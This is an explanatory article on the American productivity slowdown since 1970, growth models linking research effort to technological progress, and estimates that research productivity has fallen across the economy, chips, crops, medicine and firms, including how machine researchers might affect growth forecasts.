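# Declining research productivity and forecasts of AI-driven growth

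## What is the great stagnation, and why do economists look to ideas?

The great stagnation is the slow growth of productivity in the United States and other rich countries since about 1970. Productivity is the output an economy gets from its workers and equipment, and incomes rise about as fast as productivity over long periods. The slowdown is puzzling because rich countries have spent far more on research since 1970 than they did before. Many economists conclude that new ideas are getting harder to find, while others think firms have become worse at turning ideas into output. Forecasters now use economists' equations for growth to work out what would happen if artificial intelligence did the research. Some of them predict runaway growth, while others predict growth that speeds up slowly over decades.

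### Measuring the slowdown

The simplest measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers get more equipment or better schooling, so it tracks technology only roughly. Economists therefore use growth accounting, in which they subtract the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of costs, from the growth of output. They call the remainder growth in total factor productivity, or TFP.

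Between 1990 and 2000, for example, the output of private American businesses outside farming grew 4.0 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Their capital grew 4.7 percent a year, and their labour, counting both hours and skills, grew 2.2 percent. These figures imply that capital made up about 36 percent of costs, so the two inputs contributed 0.36 × 4.7 + 0.64 × 2.2, or roughly 3.1 percentage points of annual growth. The remaining 0.9 points were TFP growth. From 2000 to 2007 output grew more slowly, at 2.8 percent a year, but inputs grew only 1.5 percent, so TFP growth was higher, at 1.3 percent.

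TFP is a leftover, so it includes more than technology. Better management raises it, and so does a shift of workers toward more productive industries. In an article on the slowdown, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares TFP to dark matter, which cosmologists can measure without knowing what it consists of. Economists still use TFP as their main stand-in for the arrival of new ideas because no better measure covers the whole economy.

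The bureau's figures, in percent a year, show when growth slowed. Apart from rounding, the three contributions add up to the growth in output per hour in the last column.

| Period | From TFP | From more capital per hour | From skills and experience | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
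| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Growth fell abruptly after 1973, recovered for eight years around the turn of the century as computers and the internet spread, and then fell again. Most of this variation comes from TFP. The bureau estimates that the second slowdown had cost $10.9 trillion in lost output by 2018, or $95,000 per worker. The yearly TFP index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, grew 1.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 0.7 percent a year from 1973 to 2025. If the earlier pace had continued, TFP would now be about 85 percent higher.

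Over a longer period, the fast growth of 1920–70 seems like the exception. Robert Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, puts growth in output per hour at 1.50 percent a year in 1890–1920, 2.82 percent in 1920–70 and 1.62 percent in 1970–2014. Education and capital contributed about the same amount in each period, so the whole difference comes from total factor productivity (TFP), which grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as before or after.

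Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), a long guide to the debate, attributes part of the stagnation to political failures rather than technology, especially failures to distribute income and maintain demand. This may explain some of the weakness after the 2008 financial crisis, since firms that are short of customers may cut back on research and new equipment. But it fits the timing less well, because the first slowdown began in 1973, and by 2006, before the recession, output per hour was already growing more slowly than its long-run average.

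### Cowen's plateau and Gordon's special century

The phrase "great stagnation" comes from *The Great Stagnation*, a 2011 e-book by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Cowen argued that the American economy had lived on "low-hanging fruit" since the seventeenth century: free land, immigrant labour and powerful new technologies. He told Matthew Shaffer (2011) of *National Review* that schooling had been another easy gain. Around 1900, expanding schooling brought in pupils who were easy to teach and quite possibly brilliant, but a century later the pupils still dropping out were much harder to teach.

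Cowen made a similar argument about technology. Electricity, cars, radio and flush toilets raised living standards as they spread, but that source of growth ran out once almost every household had them. Ezra Klein (2011), in a review also titled *The Great Stagnation*, wrote that owning a car is very different from not owning one, but a 2010 Honda Accord is not so different from a 1992 Accord.

In 2011, the internet was the obvious counterexample to stagnation. Cowen replied that most of its benefits do not show up in GDP, and that it employs few people compared with the car industry. A reviewer for the Cato Institute doubted that "stagnation" was the right word if the unmeasured benefits were so large.

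Cowen did not expect the slowdown to last. He told Shaffer that the economy was on a plateau, with new breakthroughs coming "probably in our lifetimes", and pointed out that electricity had also taken decades to transform production. Klein thought this optimism was little more than an assertion. By January 2024 Cowen believed the slowdown had ended. In a conversation with Brink Lindsey (2024), *Reviving capitalist dynamism, with Tyler Cowen*, he dated the stagnation from 1973 to 2016 or 2017. His main explanation was that general-purpose technologies, which like fossil fuels have uses across the economy, are rare. People use one until they run into diminishing returns, then have to wait for the next. The FRED index is at least compatible with these dates. TFP has grown about 1 percent a year since 2017, which is roughly double the rate of the previous twelve years but still only about half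 the rate before 1973.

Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, published the rival account, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in 2016. He calls the years from 1870 to 1970 the special century. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), he wrote that a cluster of great inventions, chiefly electricity and the internal combustion engine, changed almost every part of daily life in that time, and that life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, his central claim is that many of these changes can happen only once. Infant mortality, the clearest case, fell from 22 percent in 1890 to less than 1 percent after 1950, so no later invention can lower it by another twenty points.

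Gordon thinks inventions since 1970 have also been impressive, but narrow, mostly serving entertainment, communication and the handling of information. In 1970 an office needed rows of clerks retyping documents on electric typewriters. By 2005 it had networked computers and flat screens, and ten years later it looked much the same. Gordon also thinks GDP figures understate the slowdown since 1970, because they leave out the value of clean running water, indoor bathrooms and infant survival, and such omissions were larger before 1970. If he is right, counting the internet's unmeasured benefits would not eliminate the slowdown.

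Gordon turned this history into a forecast for 2015 to 2040. He set aside 1994–2004, when offices and shops went digital, as a one-off. The remaining years since 1970 gave him average growth in output per hour of 1.38 percent a year, from which he made a series of deductions:

- 0.18 points for slower gains in education, leaving 1.20 percent for output per hour
- 0.40 points mainly for the retirement of the baby boomers, leaving 0.80 percent for output per person
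- 0.40 points for rising inequality, leaving 0.40 percent for the income of the median person
- 0.10 points for higher taxes or lower benefits, leaving 0.30 percent for the median person's disposable income

The last figure had averaged 1.69 percent a year from 1920 to 2014. None of the deductions is for slower invention. Gordon assumed that innovation would continue at about its usual pace since 1970, partly through robotics and artificial intelligence, and that output per hour would be 35 percent higher in 2040 than in 2015.

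The two economists largely agree about the past (Cowen calls Gordon's book great) but disagree about what kind of event the slowdown was. Cowen sees it as a gap between one broad technology and the next, which could end at any time. Gordon sees the special century as the anomaly and the years since 1970 as the best guide to the next few decades. History alone probably can't settle this, since both accounts fit the same record and neither man explains how much invention to expect from a given amount of effort. The Roots of Progress' *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a summary of Gordon's book, likens it to a murder mystery in which nobody catches the murderer, but growth theory does propose a cause for the slowdown.

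### Why ideas can sustain growth when capital cannot

A modern worker has vastly more machines than a worker in 1800 had, but adding machines cannot sustain growth on its own because capital has diminishing returns. A worker's second computer, for example, adds less than the first. According to the magazine Asterisk, a country that relied on capital alone to keep growing would have to reinvest a larger share of its output every year, and eventually more than all of it.

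As a rough calculation, suppose that 1 percent more capital yields a third of a percent more output, a common textbook value. For capital alone to raise output per worker by 2 percent a year, capital per worker must grow 6 percent a year. Capital then grows about 4 percentage points a year faster than output, so the share of output that people must reinvest rises by about 4 percent a year. If they start by reinvesting a fifth of output, they will need to reinvest all of it after about forty years.

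The economist Paul Romer solved this problem in a 1990 paper, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains that Romer divided the world into objects and ideas. Objects are rival, meaning one person's use limits another's. While a surgeon operates on one patient, for example, the next has to wait. Ideas are non-rival. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, sugar and a few cheap minerals that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Any number of parents can use the recipe at once.

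Now suppose that a firm wants to double its production of an antibiotic. It can build a second laboratory with identical equipment and equally skilled chemists, and both laboratories can follow the same instructions. Doubling the objects is enough to double the output, and nobody has to invent the antibiotic twice. If the firm also improves the instructions, output more than doubles. Jones writes output as Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X stands for all the rival inputs. For any multiple m greater than 1,

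F(A, mX) = mY, but F(mA, mX) > mY.

Economists call the second property increasing returns to scale. It matters for living standards because income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Patents restrict the use of some ideas, and people occasionally lose one, as happened with Roman concrete, but neither complication changes the basic argument.

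Non-rivalry also raises the question of who pays for research. If a firm paid its workers and the owners of its machines the full value of what each adds to output, it would have nothing left to pay the inventor. Romer solved this by assuming imperfect competition, in which firms with some market power earn profits on new products. Entrepreneurs do research to earn those profits, so they do more of it when it pays better.

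### Research productivity, research effort and the forecasting question

If growth comes from ideas and ideas come from research, it is natural to ask how much growth each unit of research yields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation that many growth models share:

growth = research productivity × research effort

Growth here means the growth rate of TFP or of a particular technology. Research effort is the number of researchers, or research spending divided by a researcher's wage. Research productivity is defined as growth divided by effort, so the equation is always true, and the empirical question is how its terms change over time. If one million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, and decades later four million produce 1 percent, research productivity has fallen by a factor of eight.

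Under this identity, slow growth despite rising research effort means that research productivity has fallen, and Bloom and colleagues report steep falls everywhere they looked. The identity does not explain the cause. Ideas may have become harder to find, or, as Asterisk argues, firms may have become worse at bringing good ideas to market. Cowen had already drawn on this line of work. According to the Cato Institute reviewer, he relied on a finding by Jones that 80 percent of growth between 1950 and 1993 came from ideas already discovered, in a way that the country could not easily repeat.

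The identity also shows why automating research matters. So far, people have done the research. A country can get more researchers by having a larger population, educating more of it or drawing workers out of other jobs, but each of these has a limit. If firms could build machine researchers as they build computers, research effort would be much less limited. More output would pay for more machine researchers, whose ideas would raise output again.

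Whether growth would then accelerate depends on how much research productivity fell. Growth would stay constant if research effort doubled every decade while productivity halved, but it would double if effort rose tenfold while productivity fell by a factor of five. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that American growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed it up. He expects weak links, the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do, to delay the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the same essay.

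## How do growth models turn research into growth?

Growth equals research productivity times research effort by definition, so the equation can't predict growth without an assumption about what determines research productivity. Growth models supply that assumption with an idea production function, which relates the rate of new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. Economists have proposed three main versions since 1990. In all of them ideas are the source of growth, but they differ on whether a country that permanently does more research will grow faster forever or only for a while.

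Every version uses A for the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and S for research effort. In the simplest versions, output per worker is proportional to A, so incomes and technology grow at the same rate.

### Romer's model: constant research, constant growth

Around 1990 American workers produced about ten times as much per hour as they had a century earlier, and economists attributed much of the increase to better technology. But in the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, technology improved by itself and nobody paid for it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made it depend on research instead. His equation is

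new ideas per year = δ · S · A

Here A is the number of designs that people have invented so far, S is the number of researchers weighted by their education, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · S

A constant number of researchers therefore produces constant growth. If one million researchers produce 2 percent growth a year, two million produce 4 percent a year for as long as they keep working.

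The result depends on the A in the first equation, which makes researchers more productive as knowledge accumulates. Romer argues that an engineer working today invents more than an equally educated one did a hundred years ago because today's engineer can build on another century of solved problems. A patent on a widget stops other firms from selling widgets, but anyone can study the patent for help in designing a different product. Romer assumes that each researcher's productivity is exactly proportional to the stock of ideas. When A doubles, each researcher has twice as many new ideas a year, which is just enough to keep percentage growth the same.

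Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If the help researchers get from past ideas grew more slowly than A, people would move out of research into manufacturing, and growth would slow. He assumed that this help grows in exact proportion to A because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were diminishing, and he left the question to future data.

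In Romer's model, and in similar ones from the early 1990s, an economy with more people has more researchers and so grows faster. Economists call this a scale effect. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth*, a short review of these models, that if the population grows exponentially, the economy's growth rate should also grow exponentially. Jones (1995) had already argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. By then the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s, according to Ha and Howitt (2006) in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*. Romer's equation predicts that such an increase would have raised growth from 2 percent a year to more than 10 percent, but growth had not risen at all.

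### Jones's model: research gets harder as technology advances

Jones kept most of Romer's model but dropped the exact proportionality. In the form that most of the later literature uses, his equation is

growth rate of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate one another's work. λ can in principle exceed 1, if researchers help one another more than they duplicate work.

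The exponent β (beta) measures how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves research productivity, so the same percentage growth requires twice as many researchers (taking λ as 1). If β is 3, each doubling cuts research productivity to an eighth.

Many papers write the equation for the number of new ideas instead of the growth rate, with A raised to the power φ = 1 − β. In this form, β combines two effects. Existing knowledge helps researchers, as Romer thought, but people also tend to make the easy discoveries first. When β is between 0 and 1, the benefit of existing knowledge outweighs the growing difficulty of discoveries, so each researcher produces more ideas as A grows, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant. When β is above 1, each researcher produces fewer ideas as A grows.

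Romer's model is the special case where β is 0 and λ is 1. If β is below 0, growth explodes even with a fixed number of researchers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of models of AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek (2023) work through the case where β is −1. If technology takes a year to double the first time, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so technology becomes infinite after two years.

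Samuel Kortum gave β a more concrete meaning in a 1997 paper, which Jones (2023) summarises in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, a set of lecture slides. In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas at random, and an idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The chance of drawing an idea better than x is proportional to x^(−β), a Pareto distribution. An idea twice as good as the current best is therefore 2^β times as rare, and researchers must make about 2^β times as many draws in total to find one. A higher β means that very good ideas are rarer. Paul Segerstrom reached a similar equation in 1998. He took an existing model in which firms keep improving the quality of their products, and assumed that each improvement is harder than the last, as Li (1998) explains in *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, a comment on Segerstrom's paper.

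### The steady growth rate

With β above 0, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. As A rises, research productivity falls, and growth fades towards zero. For growth to stay constant, S^λ · A^(−β) must stay constant, so the rise in research effort must exactly offset the fall in research productivity. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. Steady growth therefore requires

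λ × growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

or, after dividing by β,

growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S / β

Suppose research effort grows 4.5 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. Technology then grows 4.5 / 3 = 1.5 percent a year, and its growth returns to this rate after a disturbance. If technology grew 2 percent a year, research productivity would fall about 6 percent a year, which is more than the 4.5 percent rise in effort, so growth would slow. If technology grew 1 percent a year, research productivity would fall 3 percent a year and growth would speed up.

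Neither δ nor the amount of research appears in the formula. A country that permanently doubles its research effort, relative to the path it was on, therefore grows faster for a time but eventually returns to 1.5 percent a year. Its level of technology ends up higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(λ/β), or about 1.26 in the example. In Romer's model, if doubling research effort raised growth from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, technology after a century would be more than four times as high as it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening.

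Economists often write the ratio λ/β as r, the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort, the total research ever done, doubles. In the example r is a third, so cumulative research effort must double three times for technology to double once.

S cannot grow faster than the population forever. A country can move a larger share of its workers into research for a while, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as the population, at some rate n, and technology grows at λn/β. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because people choose to do research, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Research subsidies raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Growth can still exceed its long-run rate for generations. Jones (2021),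 in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes more than 80 percent of the growth in American income per person since the 1950s to sources that must eventually run out.

Jones thinks that educating researchers better cannot indefinitely replace adding more of them. If each year of education makes people 5 percent more productive, someone with twenty years of it is about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the last. To sustain growth with a constant number of researchers, each generation would have to be more capable than the last by a constant percentage, and Jones sees essentially no evidence that education works this way.

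### Product-variety models: more research spread over more products

Many growth theorists disliked the conclusion that policy cannot affect long-run growth. In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson offered another explanation for why more research had not brought faster growth. Like Jones, Young (1998), in *Growth without scale effects*, observed that research in rich countries had expanded after the war while growth had stagnated or declined. He argued that larger markets support more products, each of which needs its own researchers. Young (1995), a draft with the same title, gives the example of contraceptives. People benefit from having more types to choose from, but researchers then have to improve every type, so total research rises without any one type improving faster.

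If N is the number of products, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · S / N

where A is now the technology of a typical product. These models assume that N rises in proportion to the population. One reason is that more people means more potential entrepreneurs, each of whom needs a product of their own to earn back the cost of developing it.

In fully endogenous growth models, growth depends on the share of people or income that goes into research. Economists call them fully endogenous because policy can change that share, or Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Suppose one million researchers work on 1,000 products, or 1,000 researchers per product. If the population doubles, two million researchers work on 2,000 products, and each product improves at the same speed as before. But if the population stays the same and the government persuades twice as many people to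 become researchers, each product gets 2,000 of them and growth doubles permanently. A growing population still raises living standards somewhat, because people value variety, but growth continues even if the population stops growing.

The table compares the long-run predictions of the three kinds of model.

| Model | Growth rate of A | With constant population and research effort | If research effort doubles permanently |
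|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | δ · S | Growth stays constant | Growth doubles |
| Semi-endogenous (Jones, Kortum, Segerstrom) | δ · S^λ · A^(−β), with β above 0 | Growth fades to zero | Technology ends up 2^(λ/β) times higher, with no change in long-run growth |
| Product variety (Young, Peretto, Howitt, Dinopoulos and Thompson) | δ · S / N, with N proportional to population | Growth stays constant | Growth doubles if the research share doubled, but does not change if the population doubled |

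The usual theoretical objection to the product-variety models is that they work only if two conditions hold exactly. The number of products must grow in proportion to the population, and β must be 0 within each product. Jones shows that if the number of products grows more slowly than the population, researchers per product increase over time and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, each product gets fewer and fewer researchers, until the only growth left comes from added variety and depends on population growth.

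Semi-endogenous models also assume an exact proportionality, in their case that the population grows in proportion to its own size. In his 2021 paper, Jones defends this as a fact of biology. Cells divide and people have children, so twice as many people have about twice as many children. Nobody has given a comparable reason why twice as many ideas should lead to exactly twice as many new ones. I agree with the biology, but birth rates change, so the assumption is more reliable as a description of reproduction than as a forecast of population growth.

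### Testing the models against each other

Economists cannot easily distinguish semi-endogenous models from product-variety models using data on total research and total growth, because both were designed to fit rising research and steady growth. Ha and Howitt instead compared the trends the models predict. In a semi-endogenous model, growth should eventually slow when research effort grows more slowly. In a product-variety model, growth should hold steady as long as research's share of GDP does. They found that the growth rate of the research workforce had fallen by more than two-thirds since 1953, both in the United States and in five large rich countries combined, with no dramatic fall in American TFP growth. The United States had spent between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of its GDP on research every year from 1957 to 2000.

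Ha and Howitt then ran two formal tests. First, they checked which pairs of series are cointegrated, meaning that each series can drift but the two keep a stable relationship. Semi-endogenous theory implies such a relationship between productivity and research effort, but they did not find one. They did find strong evidence that research and GDP rise in proportion, as product-variety theory implies. Second, they fitted each theory to data from some years and used it to forecast productivity growth in others. The semi-endogenous forecasts were much worse because they kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen.

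This was good evidence against semi-endogenous theory in 2006, but it looks weaker now. The data ended around the peak of the internet boom, and American TFP growth fell by about three quarters after 2005. The growth of the American research workforce also slowed, from 3.4 percent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1 percent in 2003–18, according to Jones. Semi-endogenous theory predicts that the two would slow together, but TFP growth fell by much more than the slowdown in research growth would explain. National data are also a poor test of either theory, because firms use discoveries made in other countries.

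Measuring research productivity within a single product line tests the product-variety models more directly. If the models are right, productivity there should be constant, and it should appear to fall only in the economy as a whole, where researchers spread over more products. Jones says in his slides that he and his co-authors wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* to check this. They found that research productivity also falls within individual technologies, from computer chips to crops.

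Defenders of the product-variety models argue that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement, an argument that Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* attributes to Aghion and colleagues. Research productivity could then fall in every product line that economists follow for decades while staying constant across the changing set of products that people buy. Settling this would take data on whether new product lines start out as easy to improve as old ones did. Trammell guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity.

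### Estimates of λ and β

Economists have also estimated the exponents directly, with widely varying results. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of λ in a meta-analysis and found an average of only about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by about 15 percent. The average was higher in studies that measured research by labour or allowed for international links, and lower in studies of rich countries alone. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results.

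Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, found that estimates of φ average about 0.8, where φ, or 1 − β, measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers. This implies a β of about 0.2, so ideas get harder to find, but slowly. The average was lower in studies of rich economies and in studies that did not use patents to measure the stock of knowledge. In an earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2017) reported a confidence interval for φ that extended above 1, so these estimates do not rule out a β of 0. They noted that most recent papers favoured the product-variety models, but concluded that the evidence as a whole leaves room for semi-endogenous theory.

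A β of 0.2 is far below the β of about 3 that Jones gets from American TFP, partly because the two numbers measure different things. Many of the studies behind the lower figure count patents, and a 1 percent larger stock of patents need not raise TFP by 1 percent. If it raises TFP by only a third of a percent, a β of 0.2 for patents becomes 0.6 for TFP. Jones also assumes that λ is 1. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β, so a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5 fits the example of 4.5 and 1.5 percent as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 3. Both pairs give the same steady growth, but they differ after a sudden increase in research effort, because λ determines how much progress speeds up at first.

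### Why automated research could work differently in product-variety models

Researchers in the effective altruism movement, who have written several of the main forecasts of AI-driven growth, almost always use semi-endogenous models. Trammell worries that this is partly an accident, because Jones, the best-known advocate of these models, has long been interested in AI. In a semi-endogenous model, machine researchers add to S, and growth accelerates dramatically once machines do enough of the work. In a product-variety model, the result depends on what the extra researchers work on. If firms create new products as fast as they add machine researchers, S/N stays the same and no product improves faster. If the number of products keeps following the human population, S/N rises without limit, and so does growth.

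Trammell also noticed a strange implication of nearly all these models, which economists had apparently overlooked. A constant number of researchers per product gives exponential growth, so moving the same researchers onto fewer and fewer products would make those products improve faster and faster. The models also assume that people can make up for missing variety by consuming enough of what remains. Taken literally, the models imply that a country could produce infinite output in almost no time, without any AI, by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. Cutting variety would be enormously valuable even with realistic limits on how fast researchers can switch products. This is hard to believe, because any country or large firm could have tried it. Some later models by Peretto don't need exact values, but Trammell thinks they make this problem worse.

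Young's original model avoids the problem because extra researchers on the same product soon achieve very little in that model. An extreme version would put a ceiling on how fast any product can improve, however many researchers work on it. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, since perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would still make growth accelerate, because robots could build more robots and get steadily better at it, but the acceleration might be slow. If the ceiling were 3 percent a year, for example, the economy's growth rate would double about every 23 years.

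The alternative is to accept the implication and conclude that the economy has always wasted most of its research on needless variety, because every entrepreneur needs their own patent or trade secret. Machine researchers could then produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a few products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

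## How fast has research productivity fallen?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, is the standard source on research productivity and estimates that it has fallen by about 5 percent a year in the United States since the 1930s. The paper also measures research productivity for computer chips, four crops, several kinds of medical research and hundreds of listed companies, and finds a fall in almost every case. From the same data it estimates β, the strength of diminishing returns to ideas, which ranges from about 0.2 for chips to about 7 for corn. β varies much more than the yearly declines do and matters more for forecasts of AI-driven growth.

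### Testing whether research productivity is constant

Romer's model and the product-variety models assume that a given number of researchers, working on the same thing, always produces the same percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues took this as their null hypothesis. If it is true, the growth rate should rise in proportion to research effort. Testing it requires data over time, for each case, on the growth rate of something that research improves and the amount of research aimed at improving it.

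Figures on research spending are easier to find than counts of researchers, but wages have risen, so a dollar now buys less research. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of these graduates the money could hire. Suppose a laboratory's budget rises from $10 million to $60 million while graduate salaries rise from $20,000 to $60,000. Its research effort doubles, from 500 people to 1,000, although its spending rises sixfold. Adjusting for consumer prices instead would exaggerate the increase in research effort, because graduate wages have risen faster than prices.

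This method may understate wage growth for researchers of a given ability, because the average graduate may become less talented as more people go to college. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated their calculations with wages growing one percentage point a year faster. The decline for the whole economy shrank from 5.1 to 4.1 percent a year, and β from 3.1 to 2.5. Dividing spending by GDP per person instead gave 4.4 percent and 2.6. The declines remain large with either change.

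### The economy as a whole

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research output by TFP growth in each decade. They measure research effort by investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s. With constant research productivity, TFP growth would also have risen 23-fold, but it fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41.

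Most of this decline comes from growth in research effort, and only a factor of about 1.8 comes from slower TFP growth. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, so it must have fallen about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, which is roughly the same pace per year. The decline therefore began before the slowdown of the 1970s. The American economy still grew quickly in those earlier decades because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the decline, so falling research productivity does not cause stagnation by itself.

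American firms also use foreign ideas, so American research alone may be the wrong input to measure. The appendix compares it with the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That number has risen 3.4-fold since 1981. With these broader counts, research productivity falls by at least about as much.

The fall in aggregate research productivity also counts against the argument that new products keep replacing those that have become too hard to improve. Bloom and colleagues reason that in the extreme case where all growth comes from new products, research productivity for the economy as a whole should be constant. The productivity of research on new products could still be constant if all the additional research went into improving existing ones. They think this is unlikely, because no growth model explains why a growing population would keep the same number of people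 working on new products.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Growth stayed near that rate from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose by a factor of 18. To measure the effort, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at more than 35 companies, and used patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's spending went to chips.

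The factor of 18 is imprecise because it is sensitive to such choices. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) reported a factor of 25 from the first draft, and an article by Stanford GSB (2017) put it at 78. Even in the published paper, the fall in chip research productivity ranges from a factor of 8, with a narrow definition of chip research, to 347, with data from Intel alone. All of these are steep falls.

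For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues measured output as growth in yield per acre. Yield per farmer would also reflect better tractors, which seed research does not produce. They measured research in two ways, first counting only work on better seeds and then adding work on crop protection, such as pesticides. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Spending on corn seed research, measured by the number of researchers it could hire, rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009.

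*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) uses farm data to criticise the method of Bloom and colleagues, who generally divide growth by the number of researchers at about the same time. Research can take years to raise yields, however, and knowledge loses value as it ages. The delay probably matters little for the trend, because if research grows at a steady rate, shifting the series by ten years leaves the rate of decline the same. Ageing knowledge is a more serious problem. If pests overcome a crop's resistance, for example, breeders have to work just to keep yields where they are, and more of the research goes into maintenance as the stock of knowledge grows. Growth would still take more research, but not because new ideas had become harder to find.

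For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the estimated years of life gained from lower death rates from cancer and heart disease. They used years rather than percentage growth because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade. They measured research effort by counting either all scientific publications on each disease or only those reporting clinical trials. In a separate calculation, they compared drug companies' research effort with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year. Research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while approvals showed little trend.

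Bloom and colleagues took their company data from Compustat, a database of firms listed on American stock markets. They compared each firm's research effort with its growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. Among the 469 firms with usable sales data for three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. The baseline sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but the decline was almost as steep when they included those decades and set growth in them to 1 percent.

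These are the published estimates for most of the cases. Half-life is the time research productivity takes to halve. Medicine has no β estimate because calculating β requires a percentage growth rate.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Half-life in years | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 13 | 3.1 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
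| Corn, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | none | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
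| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
| Heart disease, publications | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | – |
| All cancers, publications | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – |
| Firms, sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
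| Firms, market value | 3 decades | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 |
| Firms, employment | 3 decades | −14.5% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Firms, sales per worker | 3 decades | −4.5% | 15 | 1.1 |

In the 2017 working paper, which many people still cite, research productivity for the whole economy falls by 5.3 percent a year and β is 3.4. The figures for chips, crops and firms are the same as in the published version.

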